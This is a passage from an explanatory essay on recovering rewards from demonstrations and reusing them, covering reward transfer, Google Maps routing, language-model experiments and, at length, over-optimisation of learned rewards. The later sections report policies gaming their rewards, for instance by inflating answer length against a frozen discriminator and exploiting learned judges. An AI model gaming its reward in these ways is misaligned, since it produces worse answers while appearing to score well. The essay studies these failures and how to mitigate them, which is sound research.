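for every state s′ that can follow s. The left side doesn't depend on the action, so f must have the same value in all the states that can follow s. Call two states linked if both can follow the same state. If chains of links connect all the states, f is constant, and the two rewards differ only by a constant. In a task of fixed length, that constant never affects the best policy. (Plain text doesn't meet the condition, since each state can follow only one earlier state, but its transitions don't change either.)

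Fu and colleagues first tested the idea on small random problems with 16 states and four actions. The state-only version recovered the true reward up to a constant, and its policy was still optimal after they changed the transitions. When the reward could also depend on actions, the new policy was only slightly better than random choice. Piot and colleagues also found in their experiments that state-only rewards worked well when the dynamics changed.

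Two harder tests used simulated control tasks. In the first, a moving point had to reach a goal in a maze, and the researchers shifted the wall to block the old path. Only adversarial IRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. In the second, they shrank and disabled the two front legs of a four-legged "ant" that had learned to run. With a policy trained on the state-only reward, the ant turned to face forwards and crawled with its hind legs. This policy scored 130, against 316 for a policy trained on the true reward and −59 for a GAIL policy transferred without further training.

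The GAIL policy was not retrained on the damaged body, so part of that gap may come from retraining. But the other IRL methods did retrain on their recovered rewards and still failed to move the ant forwards at all, so the restriction on the reward seems to matter.

Making the reward depend only on the state also lowered scores when conditions stayed the same. The score fell from 1,840 to 892 on Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, and from 1,239 to 1,089 on the undamaged ant. This is probably because a state-only reward can't represent preferences about actions, such as avoiding wasted effort.

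The choice of reinforcement learning algorithm can also make the recovered reward depend on the old environment. Soft actor-critic, a popular algorithm, adds a bonus for randomness to the reward to help the policy explore. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows that if the expert had no such bonus, the recovered reward compensates for it with a term based on the policy's log-probabilities, which depend on the old dynamics. The paper recommends recovering the reward with PPO and using soft actor-critic only to train the new policy.

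### Demonstrations from more than one environment

The proof for state-only rewards fails when actions have random outcomes. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example with two states, where the expert wants to be in the second. In one environment, actions have no effect on the next state, and in another they have almost none. The expert therefore chooses nearly at random in both, and reversing the sign of the true reward explains those choices almost as well as the true reward does. In a third environment, actions do affect the next state, and a policy trained on the reversed reward tends to leave the state the expert wants. This error occurs even though both rewards depend only on the state and the two states are linked.

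The example also meets an earlier condition for transfer, which required demonstrations from two environments that differ in a particular way. That condition is enough if one knows both experts' policies exactly. With a finite number of demonstrations, the size of the difference between the environments also matters.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure the difference as an angle. Each environment has its own set of harmless changes to the reward, namely those that amount to potential shaping there. If the angle between two environments' sets is small, some change other than adding a constant is harmless in one and nearly harmless in the other, so the second set of demonstrations does little to rule it out. If both experts are within ε̂ of optimal under the recovered reward, then a policy trained on that reward in any other environment falls short under the true reward by at most

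ε̂ / (C · sin²(θ/2))

where θ is the angle and C depends on the problem. Halving a small angle therefore makes the bound about four times as large. C can be tiny, too. For the usual entropy bonus, the bound contains the factor |A|^(2+H), where |A| is the number of actions and H = 1/(1 − γ). With four actions and γ = 0.9, that factor alone is about 17 million. These are worst cases, and the researchers leave open when they can be improved.

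A reward learned from demonstrations in a single environment has been guaranteed to transfer only to environments with similar dynamics. A developer who expects larger changes should probably record experts in several environments, chosen so that the experts' actions have clear and different consequences.

In their experiment, wind sometimes pushed an agent on a grid an extra cell. They learned a reward from two experts, one in a north wind and one in an east wind, then used it to train new policies in a south wind and on a windless grid with rearranged controls. The reward transferred better when the winds during the demonstrations were stronger, which made the angle larger.

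### Route choice in Google Maps

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes the best example of a recovered reward in use outside a laboratory. The road network has 200 million states, where each state is a road segment and each action is a turn. The demonstrations were 110 million routes that people had travelled while using navigation, with another 10 million for validation. Training the final worldwide model took 1.4 GPU-years.

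The condition that changes here is the destination. A policy stored as a table would need an entry for every combination of current segment, turn and destination, 200 million times as many entries as a reward needs. The reward of a segment is the same wherever the trip ends, so Google can compute it once, store it, and use a fast graph search to find the best route for each request. Reusing the reward therefore takes almost no extra computation. But in most robotics and language-model tasks, a new use of the reward requires another round of reinforcement learning.

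The baseline was the fastest route, adjusted by hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. Worldwide, it exactly matched about 43 per cent of the routes drivers took, and the recovered reward matched about 50 per cent, a reported relative gain of 15.9 per cent. For mopeds and other two-wheelers, tested in nine metropolitan areas, matches rose from about 45 to 56 per cent, a relative gain of 24.1 per cent.

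The form of the reward mattered more than the choice of IRL algorithm. In the same nine areas, the baseline matched 42.7 per cent of car journeys. A neural network that scored segments by features such as travel time and road type raised this to 46.3 per cent. Adding a separate learned value for every segment, 360 million values worldwide, raised it to 50.3 per cent. For driving, the researchers' new algorithm was only 0.4 per cent better than the next-best IRL method.

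Some of the separate values correct errors in the map. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a good route as private because it had a gate, although the gate is never closed. The model learned a large positive correction for that segment. This correction helps with any trip through that part of Nottingham, but not in Manila. Accuracy dropped when the researchers tested regional models outside their own regions.

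The experiment didn't include a cloned policy, because running one at every step of every request would have been too slow. The gain is over a hand-tuned formula, so it doesn't measure how much better IRL is than direct imitation. The result does suggest that a recovered reward is attractive when one description of the goal applies to a huge number of slightly different problems and planning takes little computation.

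### Training language models with one reward

For language models, Fanconi and colleagues tested reuse most broadly with R-AIRL, a method meant to learn a single reward that could train a policy, rank its answers and locate its mistakes. Its classifier learns to distinguish sound reasoning from faulty reasoning, which includes expert solutions with errors inserted.

They used three sets of questions. GSM8K has school mathematics problems, MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions on many subjects with up to ten options, and MedReason has questions from medical examinations. For each model and task, they tried a reward at the end of the answer, one every 15 tokens, and one at every token. The table gives accuracy in per cent. For R-AIRL, it shows the best of the three versions.

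| Task | Model | SFT | R-AIRL | RL with a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1 | 85.8 | 89.0 |
| GSM8K | Llama3.1-8B | 66.6 | 80.6 | 83.3 |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-4B | 76.6 | 90.4 | 91.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 | 50.6 | 53.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | Llama3.1-8B | 47.2 | 43.3 | 48.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen3-4B | 53.9 | 55.6 | 57.1 |
| MedReason | Qwen2.5-7B | 65.4 | 67.1 | 69.2 |
| MedReason | Llama3.1-8B | 79.5 | 77.6 | 82.8 |
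| MedReason | Qwen3-4B | 67.4 | 69.2 | 71.8 |

R-AIRL won in seven of the nine settings. The version with a single reward at the end won in the same seven, so having three attempts doesn't explain the result. But only the leads on school mathematics, of about 14 to 16 points, are clearly larger than the statistical uncertainty. The other four are 1.7 to 2.5 points. SFT won with Llama3.1-8B on both other tasks. On the much harder AIME competition problems, where Qwen3-4B was the only model tested, every method solved fewer than 5 per cent.

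R-AIRL also has an advantage in this comparison that has little to do with inferring a reward. It labels each rollout by whether the final answer matches the expert's, whereas SFT never uses the expert's answers to check the model's attempts. On GSM8K, these labels are almost the same as a verifier's, which may explain why R-AIRL performed almost as well as reinforcement learning with a verifier. A fairer baseline would run SFT on the model's own rollouts whose final answers match the expert's.

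### Ranking answers and locating errors

Fanconi and colleagues tested the reward as a ranking tool by sampling 16 answers per question and keeping the one with the highest reward. This was better than choosing at random in 26 of 27 settings, with a median gain of 2.5 points. The largest gain, 17.4 points, came from a policy that had trained badly. Qwen2.5-7B trained with a reward at every token solved only 38.4 per cent of GSM8K problems, and ranking raised that to 55.7 per cent, still well below SFT's 70.1.

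A simpler way to use 16 samples is to take the most common final answer. On answers from the SFT models, this voting method beat choosing by reward in 13 of 18 comparisons. For example, voting raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on GSM8K by 15.6 points, while the best of its three rewards raised it by 11.3. Weighting the votes by reward usually added a little more, increasing the gain in this case to as much as 16.4 points.

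The reward was more useful with few samples. Two answers can't form a majority unless they agree, but choosing between them by reward still improved GSM8K accuracy by 2.3 to 6.4 points. Voting is also impossible when good answers are worded differently, as with replies to the student. A reward could still rank those answers, though the experiments didn't include any open-ended tasks.

The rewards also worked on another model's answers. The researchers used rewards built on Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B, each trained on one of the three tasks, to rank answers from Qwen2.5-7B on all three. All 18 combinations improved accuracy. However, the four results for medical rewards on the other two tasks exactly match the results for rewards trained on those tasks, which looks like a copying error. The other 14 gains range from 1.9 to 13.0 points.

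Oddly, the Qwen3-4B reward trained on school mathematics raised the MMLU-Pro score by 9.3 points, while the one trained on MMLU-Pro raised it by only 1.9. Perhaps part of what transfers is a general sign of quality, such as whether the reasoning reaches a clear conclusion.

To test whether the reward could locate errors, Fanconi and colleagues changed one operator or number in the reasoning of correct solutions to GSM8K problems. They guessed that the error was where the reward dropped most sharply. With a reward at every token, the guess was within one token of the error 48 to 66 per cent of the time, compared with about 12 per cent by chance. The paper's highest figure, 86 per cent, came from a test that used a reward every 15 tokens and accepted guesses within seven tokens of the error. Chance on that test was 56 per cent.

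The classifier had trained on the same kinds of inserted error, so these figures may overstate how well it would find a model's natural mistakes. The paper offers only examples of those. Using the reward to find errors also conflicts with using it for training, because finding an error to within one token requires a reward at every token, which was the least stable version for training.

### Reading a reward to learn what a system was trained for

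A reward can also be worth recovering just to describe what a system pursues. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tried this on two small language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They used reinforcement learning with a known reward to train the models to write less toxic text, then attempted to recover that reward from the models' outputs.

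Their reward was a single linear layer applied to a language model's internal representation of a sentence. They trained it to score non-toxic outputs produced after reinforcement learning above toxic outputs produced before it, with a larger penalty for misranked pairs. On test sentences, the recovered reward distinguished toxic from non-toxic text with 84 per cent accuracy for the smaller model and 89 per cent for the larger.

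The researchers then retrained the original models with the recovered rewards. For the smaller model, the rate of toxic continuations fell from 12.4 per cent to 6.2 per cent, about the same as the 6.7 per cent reached with the known reward. For the larger model, both rewards lowered the rate only from about 24 per cent to 22 per cent. When the first round of reinforcement learning had gone badly, the smaller model's recovered reward was no better than guessing, and training on it raised the rate to 16.5 per cent.

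The experiment is limited as an audit because the researchers already knew that toxicity was the target and sorted the outputs by toxicity before fitting the reward. An auditor could use the method to check for a suspected objective, but would be unlikely to discover one that nobody had thought of.

The recovered reward also wasn't unique. Joselowitz and colleagues saved the smaller model's reward after each of 60 passes through the data. Eight of these rewards classified text about equally well, but some strongly penalized toxic sentences while others mostly gave high scores to harmless ones. The researchers consider this variety useful because a developer can choose the reward that suits the task. But it is a problem for anyone who wants to know what reward the system was trained on, because which of the eight is closest to it can't be determined from the outputs.

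A linear layer over a language model's internal features is also hard to read. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) instead recovers rewards as Python programs. It gives a language model states from expert demonstrations and from random behaviour, and the model writes several functions meant to score the expert's states higher. GRACE then gives the model promising functions, along with states they score wrongly, to improve. It keeps the best functions and repeats the process. It can also train a policy on the best function and add that policy's behaviour to the negative examples, which helps expose loopholes in the function.

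On BabyAI, a set of small grid worlds with instructions such as opening two doors, GRACE used eight expert demonstrations per task. A policy trained on its reward for a mixture of tasks succeeded 92 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent for one trained on the true reward. GAIL succeeded 31 per cent of the time with 2,000 demonstrations per task. These tasks suit GRACE because they end on success and the researchers counted only the expert's last state as a positive example. The program therefore had to detect a finished task, not measure the agent's progress towards it.

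The language model may also have seen code for these public tasks, so Sapora and colleagues added three new ones. On one of them, which involved matching doors, GRACE's policy succeeded 35 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for the true reward and 20 per cent for GAIL.

Parts of a program are easier to reuse than parts of a neural network. When GRACE worked on many tasks at once, it wrote fewer new functions after about ten rounds and reused existing ones more, such as one that finds the agent's position. A developer could also read the program and delete a line that rewards length, or examine the few coefficients in Wiliński and colleagues' reward.

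The method works less well when a state is a long list of numbers or an image. On a simulated humanoid, it scored about 5,900, while GAIL with 200 demonstrations scored 6,500. Replies to the student would be difficult for a similar reason, because a short program can count words or check for a draft email but can't easily measure how good the advice is.

### When reuse repays the cost

Whether reuse justifies the cost of recovering a reward depends on how often the developer reuses it and what the alternative would cost. Let F be the cost of recovering the reward from demonstrations the developer already has. Each new use then costs r for reinforcement learning. Without the reward, each new use costs d for new demonstrations and s for SFT. If both routes give equally good results, the reward is cheaper after n uses when

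F + nr < n(d + s)

so it breaks even after F/(d + s − r) uses. If r is at least as large as d + s, it never does.

As an invented example, suppose recovering the reward costs $60,000, including the search for settings that work. Without the reward, each new use would need 1,000 expert replies at $15 each, so d is $15,000, and SFT would cost another $500. Reinforcement learning on the stored reward costs $3,500, including a check of the results by people. This saves $12,000 per use, so the reward breaks even after five uses. But if 100 new replies were enough, d would be $1,500. Collecting them and running SFT would cost $2,000, less than the reinforcement learning, so the reward would never repay its cost.

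Failed transfers make the reward less worthwhile. If a quarter of the new uses failed and the developer had to collect demonstrations for them, the average saving would fall to $8,125 and it would take eight uses to recover the reward's cost. But in Google Maps, r is close to zero and every journey is a new use.

New demonstrations may also not be the cheapest alternative. For shorter answers, the cheapest might be to train the SFT model on a length penalty with a KL term. If that also cost about $3,500 and worked equally well, each reuse of the reward would save nothing. The developer should replace d + s in the formula with the cost of the cheapest method that gives good enough answers.

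## How training exploits errors in a recovered reward

The break-even calculation assumes that a stored reward still measures quality each time a developer trains on it, but training can undermine that assumption. Every recovered reward overrates some answers, and reinforcement learning pushes the model towards high-scoring answers even when the reward overrates them. The result is over-optimisation, in which the score from the learned reward keeps rising while real quality stalls or falls. A clone still makes mistakes, but direct imitation largely avoids over-optimisation because SFT does not search for answers that score well.

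### A small error under growing pressure

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates the problem with three possible answers, which could be replies to the student. Before training, the model gives a good reply 49 per cent of the time, a vague one 49 per cent and a long, repetitive one 2 per cent. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, in that order. Suppose the recovered reward is 0.6 times the quality, plus a mistaken bonus of 0.4 for the long reply. The rewards are then 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. The table gives the best policy for this reward as the KL weight β falls.

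| β | Good reply | Vague reply | Long reply | Average recovered reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 78% | 13% | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 75% | 2% | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 14% | 0% | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

At first, training mostly replaces vague replies with good ones. Once few vague replies remain, the long reply displaces the good ones. The recovered reward rises throughout, so a developer who watched only the reward would choose the worst policy. Testing the reward on typical answers before training would have revealed little, because 98 per cent of the model's output then consisted of good and vague replies, which the reward ranks correctly.

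### How quality rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. To avoid paying for huge numbers of human judgements, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to compare pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on these comparisons, then optimised a policy against each one and tracked the policy's score from the gold model.

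The gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain under reinforcement learning was close to

d(a − b log d)

where a and b are constants fitted to the experiment. This curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at e ≈ 2.7 times that distance, so a policy that goes far enough past the peak loses everything it gained. Larger reward models had a smaller b, which moves the peak further out. More comparisons also reduced over-optimisation, but below about 2,000 the reward models hardly learned anything.

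Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. In their model, the largest achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on the policy's KL divergence. The gain grows slowly with M because the policy can learn only about answers that appear in the data, and the best of m random answers is about √(2 log m) standard deviations above average. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the achievable gain by only about 41 per cent, even if K is large enough not to limit it.

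Their experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and the formula fitted the peak gold scores closely. However, they selected or reweighted sampled answers and didn't train a policy. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses much more KL than selection for the same improvement, so a developer can't use log M directly as the KL limit for a training run. Both studies also used comparisons rather than demonstrations. A few thousand demonstrations probably support a similarly limited search, but nobody seems to have measured this.

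### Recent measurements on learned judges

Mathematical proofs allow a cleaner test, because the program Lean can check every one. *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (2026) trained policies on rewards that came partly from Lean and partly from a fixed model that predicts Lean's verdict. Despite the rewards from Lean, the share of invalid proofs that this model accepted rose during training from 17.8 to 28.9 per cent. For a simpler classifier, it rose from 37.0 to 74.1 per cent.

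In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained creative-writing policies with language models as judges, which compared pairs of stories. A separate 32-billion-parameter judge, trained on Reddit votes, rated the results. With one 4-billion-parameter judge as the reward, the policy's rating peaked at 803 and then fell to 501. On the usual Elo scale, the separate judge would prefer stories from the policy at its peak about 85 per cent of the time.

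A more accurate judge didn't necessarily train a better policy. Judges that reasoned before their verdict were more accurate on human-written stories than judges that answered immediately, but the reasoning judges produced policies with lower peak ratings in seven of eight matched settings. A version of the judge with 79.2 per cent accuracy was also a better reward than a later version with 82.3 per cent. A developer can't choose a reward by held-out accuracy alone.

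The separate judge is also a learned model, and a policy could exploit its preferences. In one setting, 94 per cent of the stories from a highly rated policy had the same opening line. When Raychev and colleagues used a different model to compare the two kinds of policy, it preferred those trained by the immediate judges in 42 of 80 cases, too few to confirm the difference.

Dropping the separate reward model doesn't remove the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that DPO and similar methods follow the same kind of curve as reinforcement learning on a separate reward. DPO trains on fixed answers, but it still pushes the policy towards whatever distinguishes the preferred answers from the rejected ones.

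### PARED: a reward with eight features

All of these rewards came from comparisons or correctness labels. For a reward fitted to demonstrations, the most detailed evidence comes from Wiliński and colleagues, whose method is called PARED. It reduces each answer to eight numbers:

- a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score, which a 27-billion-parameter language model assigns;
- the shares of the answer that belong to each of five topics, which an algorithm finds from word frequencies;
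- the answer's length in tokens, divided by 2,048.

A logistic discriminator then estimates the probability D that an answer came from the expert. It computes the log-odds as a weighted sum of the eight numbers, their squares and their pairwise products, with 44 weights in all. The policy trains on log D with a KL weight of 0.01, while the algorithm repeatedly refits the discriminator to the policy's recent answers.

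The expert was GPT-5.1, which answered each of 2,000 prompts twice, once for adults and once for children of about 9 to 13. Each audience had its own discriminator, but a single policy answered for both, given a label for the audience. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared each trained policy's answers with those of the same model before any of this training. The table gives win rates in per cent, excluding ties, for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model.

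| Training | Qwen, adults | Qwen, children | Qwen, both | Gemma, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 71.9 | 85.8 | 79.0 | 50.1 |
| SFT, then DPO | 75.9 | 87.9 | 82.0 | 54.2 |
| SFT, then RL on the average of helpfulness and harmlessness | 68.6 | 79.0 | 73.8 | 75.9 |
| SFT, then PARED | 80.1 | 91.5 | 85.8 | 61.8 |
| PARED without SFT | 75.3 | 68.7 | 72.1 | 51.7 |

On Qwen, PARED after SFT did best for both audiences. Without SFT, PARED did slightly better than SFT alone for adults but much worse for children, so it did worse overall. Eight numbers are probably too few to describe how to talk to a child, whereas a model can learn this from the text through SFT. But with only 500 demonstrations, PARED reached 64.6 per cent without SFT and 65.5 per cent after it, compared with 57.9 per cent for SFT alone. On a second dataset, with demonstrations from DeepSeek-V3.2, PARED reached 71.7 per cent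 without SFT and 66.6 per cent after it, compared with 56.1 per cent for SFT alone.

The Gemma results are less favourable. PARED improved on SFT for children but not for adults, and a plain average of the two scores beat it by 14 points. With this model, the developer would have done better to ignore the demonstrations after SFT.

It is also unclear why PARED improves an SFT model. Before PARED began, the Qwen discriminator could barely distinguish the SFT model's answers from the expert's, scoring a random expert answer above a random SFT answer 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Training then moved the policy further from the expert on the eight features, yet its win rate rose. The helpfulness and harmlessness scores may explain this, because they add another model's judgement to the reward and resemble the final judge's criteria. Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge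 that their single judge may also reward style or length. Their demonstrations came from a model, so the results may not hold for human experts, and the published error margins don't cover variation between training runs.

### When the reward paid for length

Wiliński and colleagues repeated the post-SFT Qwen experiment with a discriminator that was fitted once before training and then frozen. The policy's average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, while the expert's averaged 532. The policy's win rate against the original model was 58.1 per cent, compared with 79.0 per cent after SFT alone. When the discriminator was refitted during training, the average length ended at 648 tokens, and the resulting policy won 84.2 per cent of direct comparisons with the one trained on the frozen reward.

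The frozen discriminator's weights show what went wrong. With ℓ as the length divided by 2,048, the length terms in the log-odds were

- for adults, 2.57ℓ + 2.75ℓ²
- for children, 3.75ℓ + 0.88ℓ²

The discriminator's weights on ℓ and ℓ² are both positive, so each extra token raises the score by more than the one before it. To favour the expert's typical length, the discriminator would need a negative weight on ℓ², so that the score peaked and then fell. For adults, these two terms alone make the odds that an answer is the expert's about ten times as high at 1,480 tokens as at 574, with everything else about the answer identical.

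For children, the recovered reward gave the product of length and harmlessness a weight of +4.32 and the product of length and helpfulness a weight of −4.52. Extra length therefore raised the score most for answers that were safe but unhelpful, such as a very long refusal.

The expert didn't write at such length, so the discriminator was extrapolating. It probably also had little to learn from, because the expert and the SFT model were so similar on these features. The frozen reward did not cause the same growth in length when training started from the original model, which the discriminator could distinguish from the expert much more easily.

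Demonstrations provide an easy way to spot signs of this kind of failure. By the end of training, the frozen reward scored a held-out expert answer above a policy answer only 7.6 per cent of the time. A developer who also saw that the policy's answers were nearly three times as long as the expert's would have good reason to stop training, although the low percentage alone could mean that the policy had surpassed the expert.

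A similar failure occurred in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025), which trained a student on a discriminator's score instead of a teacher's token probabilities. When the discriminator was frozen, the student began exploiting its score after about 300 steps and wrote answers of up to 1,300 tokens. The student was stable for thousands of steps when the discriminator kept training.

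### Removing the feature

Wiliński and colleagues also trained policies without the length feature. The table gives win rates in per cent. The researchers evaluated the two sets of features in separate batches, so the safest comparison is between the frozen and refitted columns.

| Features | Starting model | Frozen reward | Refitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight, including length | Original | 67.0 | 72.1 |
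| Eight, including length | SFT | 58.1 | 85.8 |
| Seven, without length | Original | 83.2 | 84.6 |
| Seven, without length | SFT | 83.7 | 84.6 |

When length was removed from the reward, freezing the reward made almost no difference. However, the reward can then no longer reflect how long the expert thinks an answer should be. This matters little to a developer who plans to set the length separately, though the helpfulness score might still favour longer answers indirectly.

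This remedy works only if the reward uses a short list of named features. A neural network that reads the whole answer can infer its length from the text, and has no single weight for length that the developer could delete. The developer also has to know which feature to remove. Length is easy to suspect and measure, but an exploit that depends on tone or false confidence might not correspond to any one feature.

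### What refitting costs

Refitting works because an exploit soon becomes common in the policy's answers. Once many of them are too long, for example, a long answer is more likely to have come from the policy than from the expert, so the next fit lowers the weight on length. Gao and colleagues estimated from their formula that if a developer covers the same distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward for each, the final gold score should rise by b · d · log k. Each doubling of the number of stages would therefore add the same amount.

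Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated refitting of the reward, using a gold reward model instead of people to label the comparisons. The gap between the learned and gold scores narrowed over four rounds but never closed, and most methods gained little after the third. Keeping the comparisons from every round worked best, although fitting the reward then takes more computation each round. Restarting the policy from the SFT model each round was most reliable, because a policy that had already over-optimised was hard to repair.

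Each of those rounds needed new judgements of the policy's answers, whereas refitting a reward to demonstrations needs none. In PARED, refitting means solving a small logistic regression, which takes almost no compute compared with generating the answers.

Refitting can also make training unstable. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) reports that a constantly changing reward destabilised a policy that accompanies a musician with chords. The remedy was to update the discriminator once for every five policy updates at first, and later only when the policy was scoring well against it. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) instead stabilises the reward by keeping some comparisons in its training data as the policy changes. Wiliński and colleagues saw no instability, perhaps because their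 discriminator is simple.

Refitting the reward does not always prevent the length problem either. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) found that answers grew much longer under standard adversarial distillation, even though that method keeps updating its discriminator.

### Storing a reward that has to be refitted

If a reward is safe only while an algorithm keeps refitting it, the developer has no finished reward to store and combine with other terms. A policy can exploit the first version, and the last version is specialised to one policy's remaining mistakes. PARED's final discriminator scored expert answers above the policy's only about 54 per cent of the time.

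The developer could store the demonstrations and the training procedure instead, and refit the reward for each new use. That works when the goal is still to resemble the expert, but it conflicts with a length penalty. Suppose the expert's replies to students average 80 tokens and the penalty shortens the policy's to 30. A discriminator that can detect length will learn that short replies come from the policy and lower their scores. The same mechanism that held PARED's answers near 648 tokens would work against a target of 200. A larger penalty might overcome this, but the right size would change with every refit.

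Refitting the reward works against any change that makes answers less like the expert's, including changes the developer wants. Hiding the relevant feature from the discriminator avoids this conflict, so among published results, PARED's frozen seven-feature reward comes closest to one that a developer could store and combine with a length penalty. Wiliński and colleagues didn't test that combination. A frozen reward that works for one training run could still fail when a length penalty is added, because the penalty would lead the policy to short answers unlike those in the original fit.

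### KL penalties and other added terms

A KL penalty limits how far a policy can move from the SFT model to exploit errors, but some exploits require very little KL. PARED's frozen run had a KL weight of 0.01 and still failed. Suppose the SFT model would continue past the natural end of an answer 5 per cent of the time, and the trained policy always continues. That choice adds log 20 ≈ 3 to the KL divergence, which at a weight of 0.01 reduces the reward by 0.03. If the discriminator initially gave the answer even odds, lengthening it from 574 to 1,480 tokens would raise log D by about 0.6 through the two adult length terms. The penalty would cancel that gain only after twenty such choices.

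A stronger penalty would prevent this, but it would also limit improvements. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, and didn't improve the best score available at a given distance. Raychev and colleagues got their best results with the weakest regularisation they tried. The policy's rating peaked at 1,122, compared with 357 under the strongest. The right strength therefore varies, and finding it requires a measure of quality other than the reward.

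The developer can also penalise a known exploit directly. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) does this with Dynalize, a method that looks for suspicious patterns in the policy's answers during training and adds or updates penalties for them. In clinical counselling and creative writing, Dynalize allowed longer training and produced better answers than the reward model alone. Retraining the reward model on the discovered patterns did not prevent exploitation, and the model's accuracy on test data barely changed. Dynalize can penalise a pattern only after it has appeared in the policy's answers, and the experiments covered one kind of task at a time.

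Adding a sound term to an exploitable reward doesn't always prevent exploitation, although VARL's discriminator did stop its policy from exploiting a flawed verifier. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) trained a policy on a frozen model's scores for each step of a mathematical solution. The policy stopped marking its final answers in the required way, and accuracy fell to 4.3 per cent. Accuracy was still only 4.0 per cent when a reward for correct final answers was added. Similarly, a length correction in DPO changed the trade-off between KL and win rate but didn't prevent over-optimisation, and may have made it worse.
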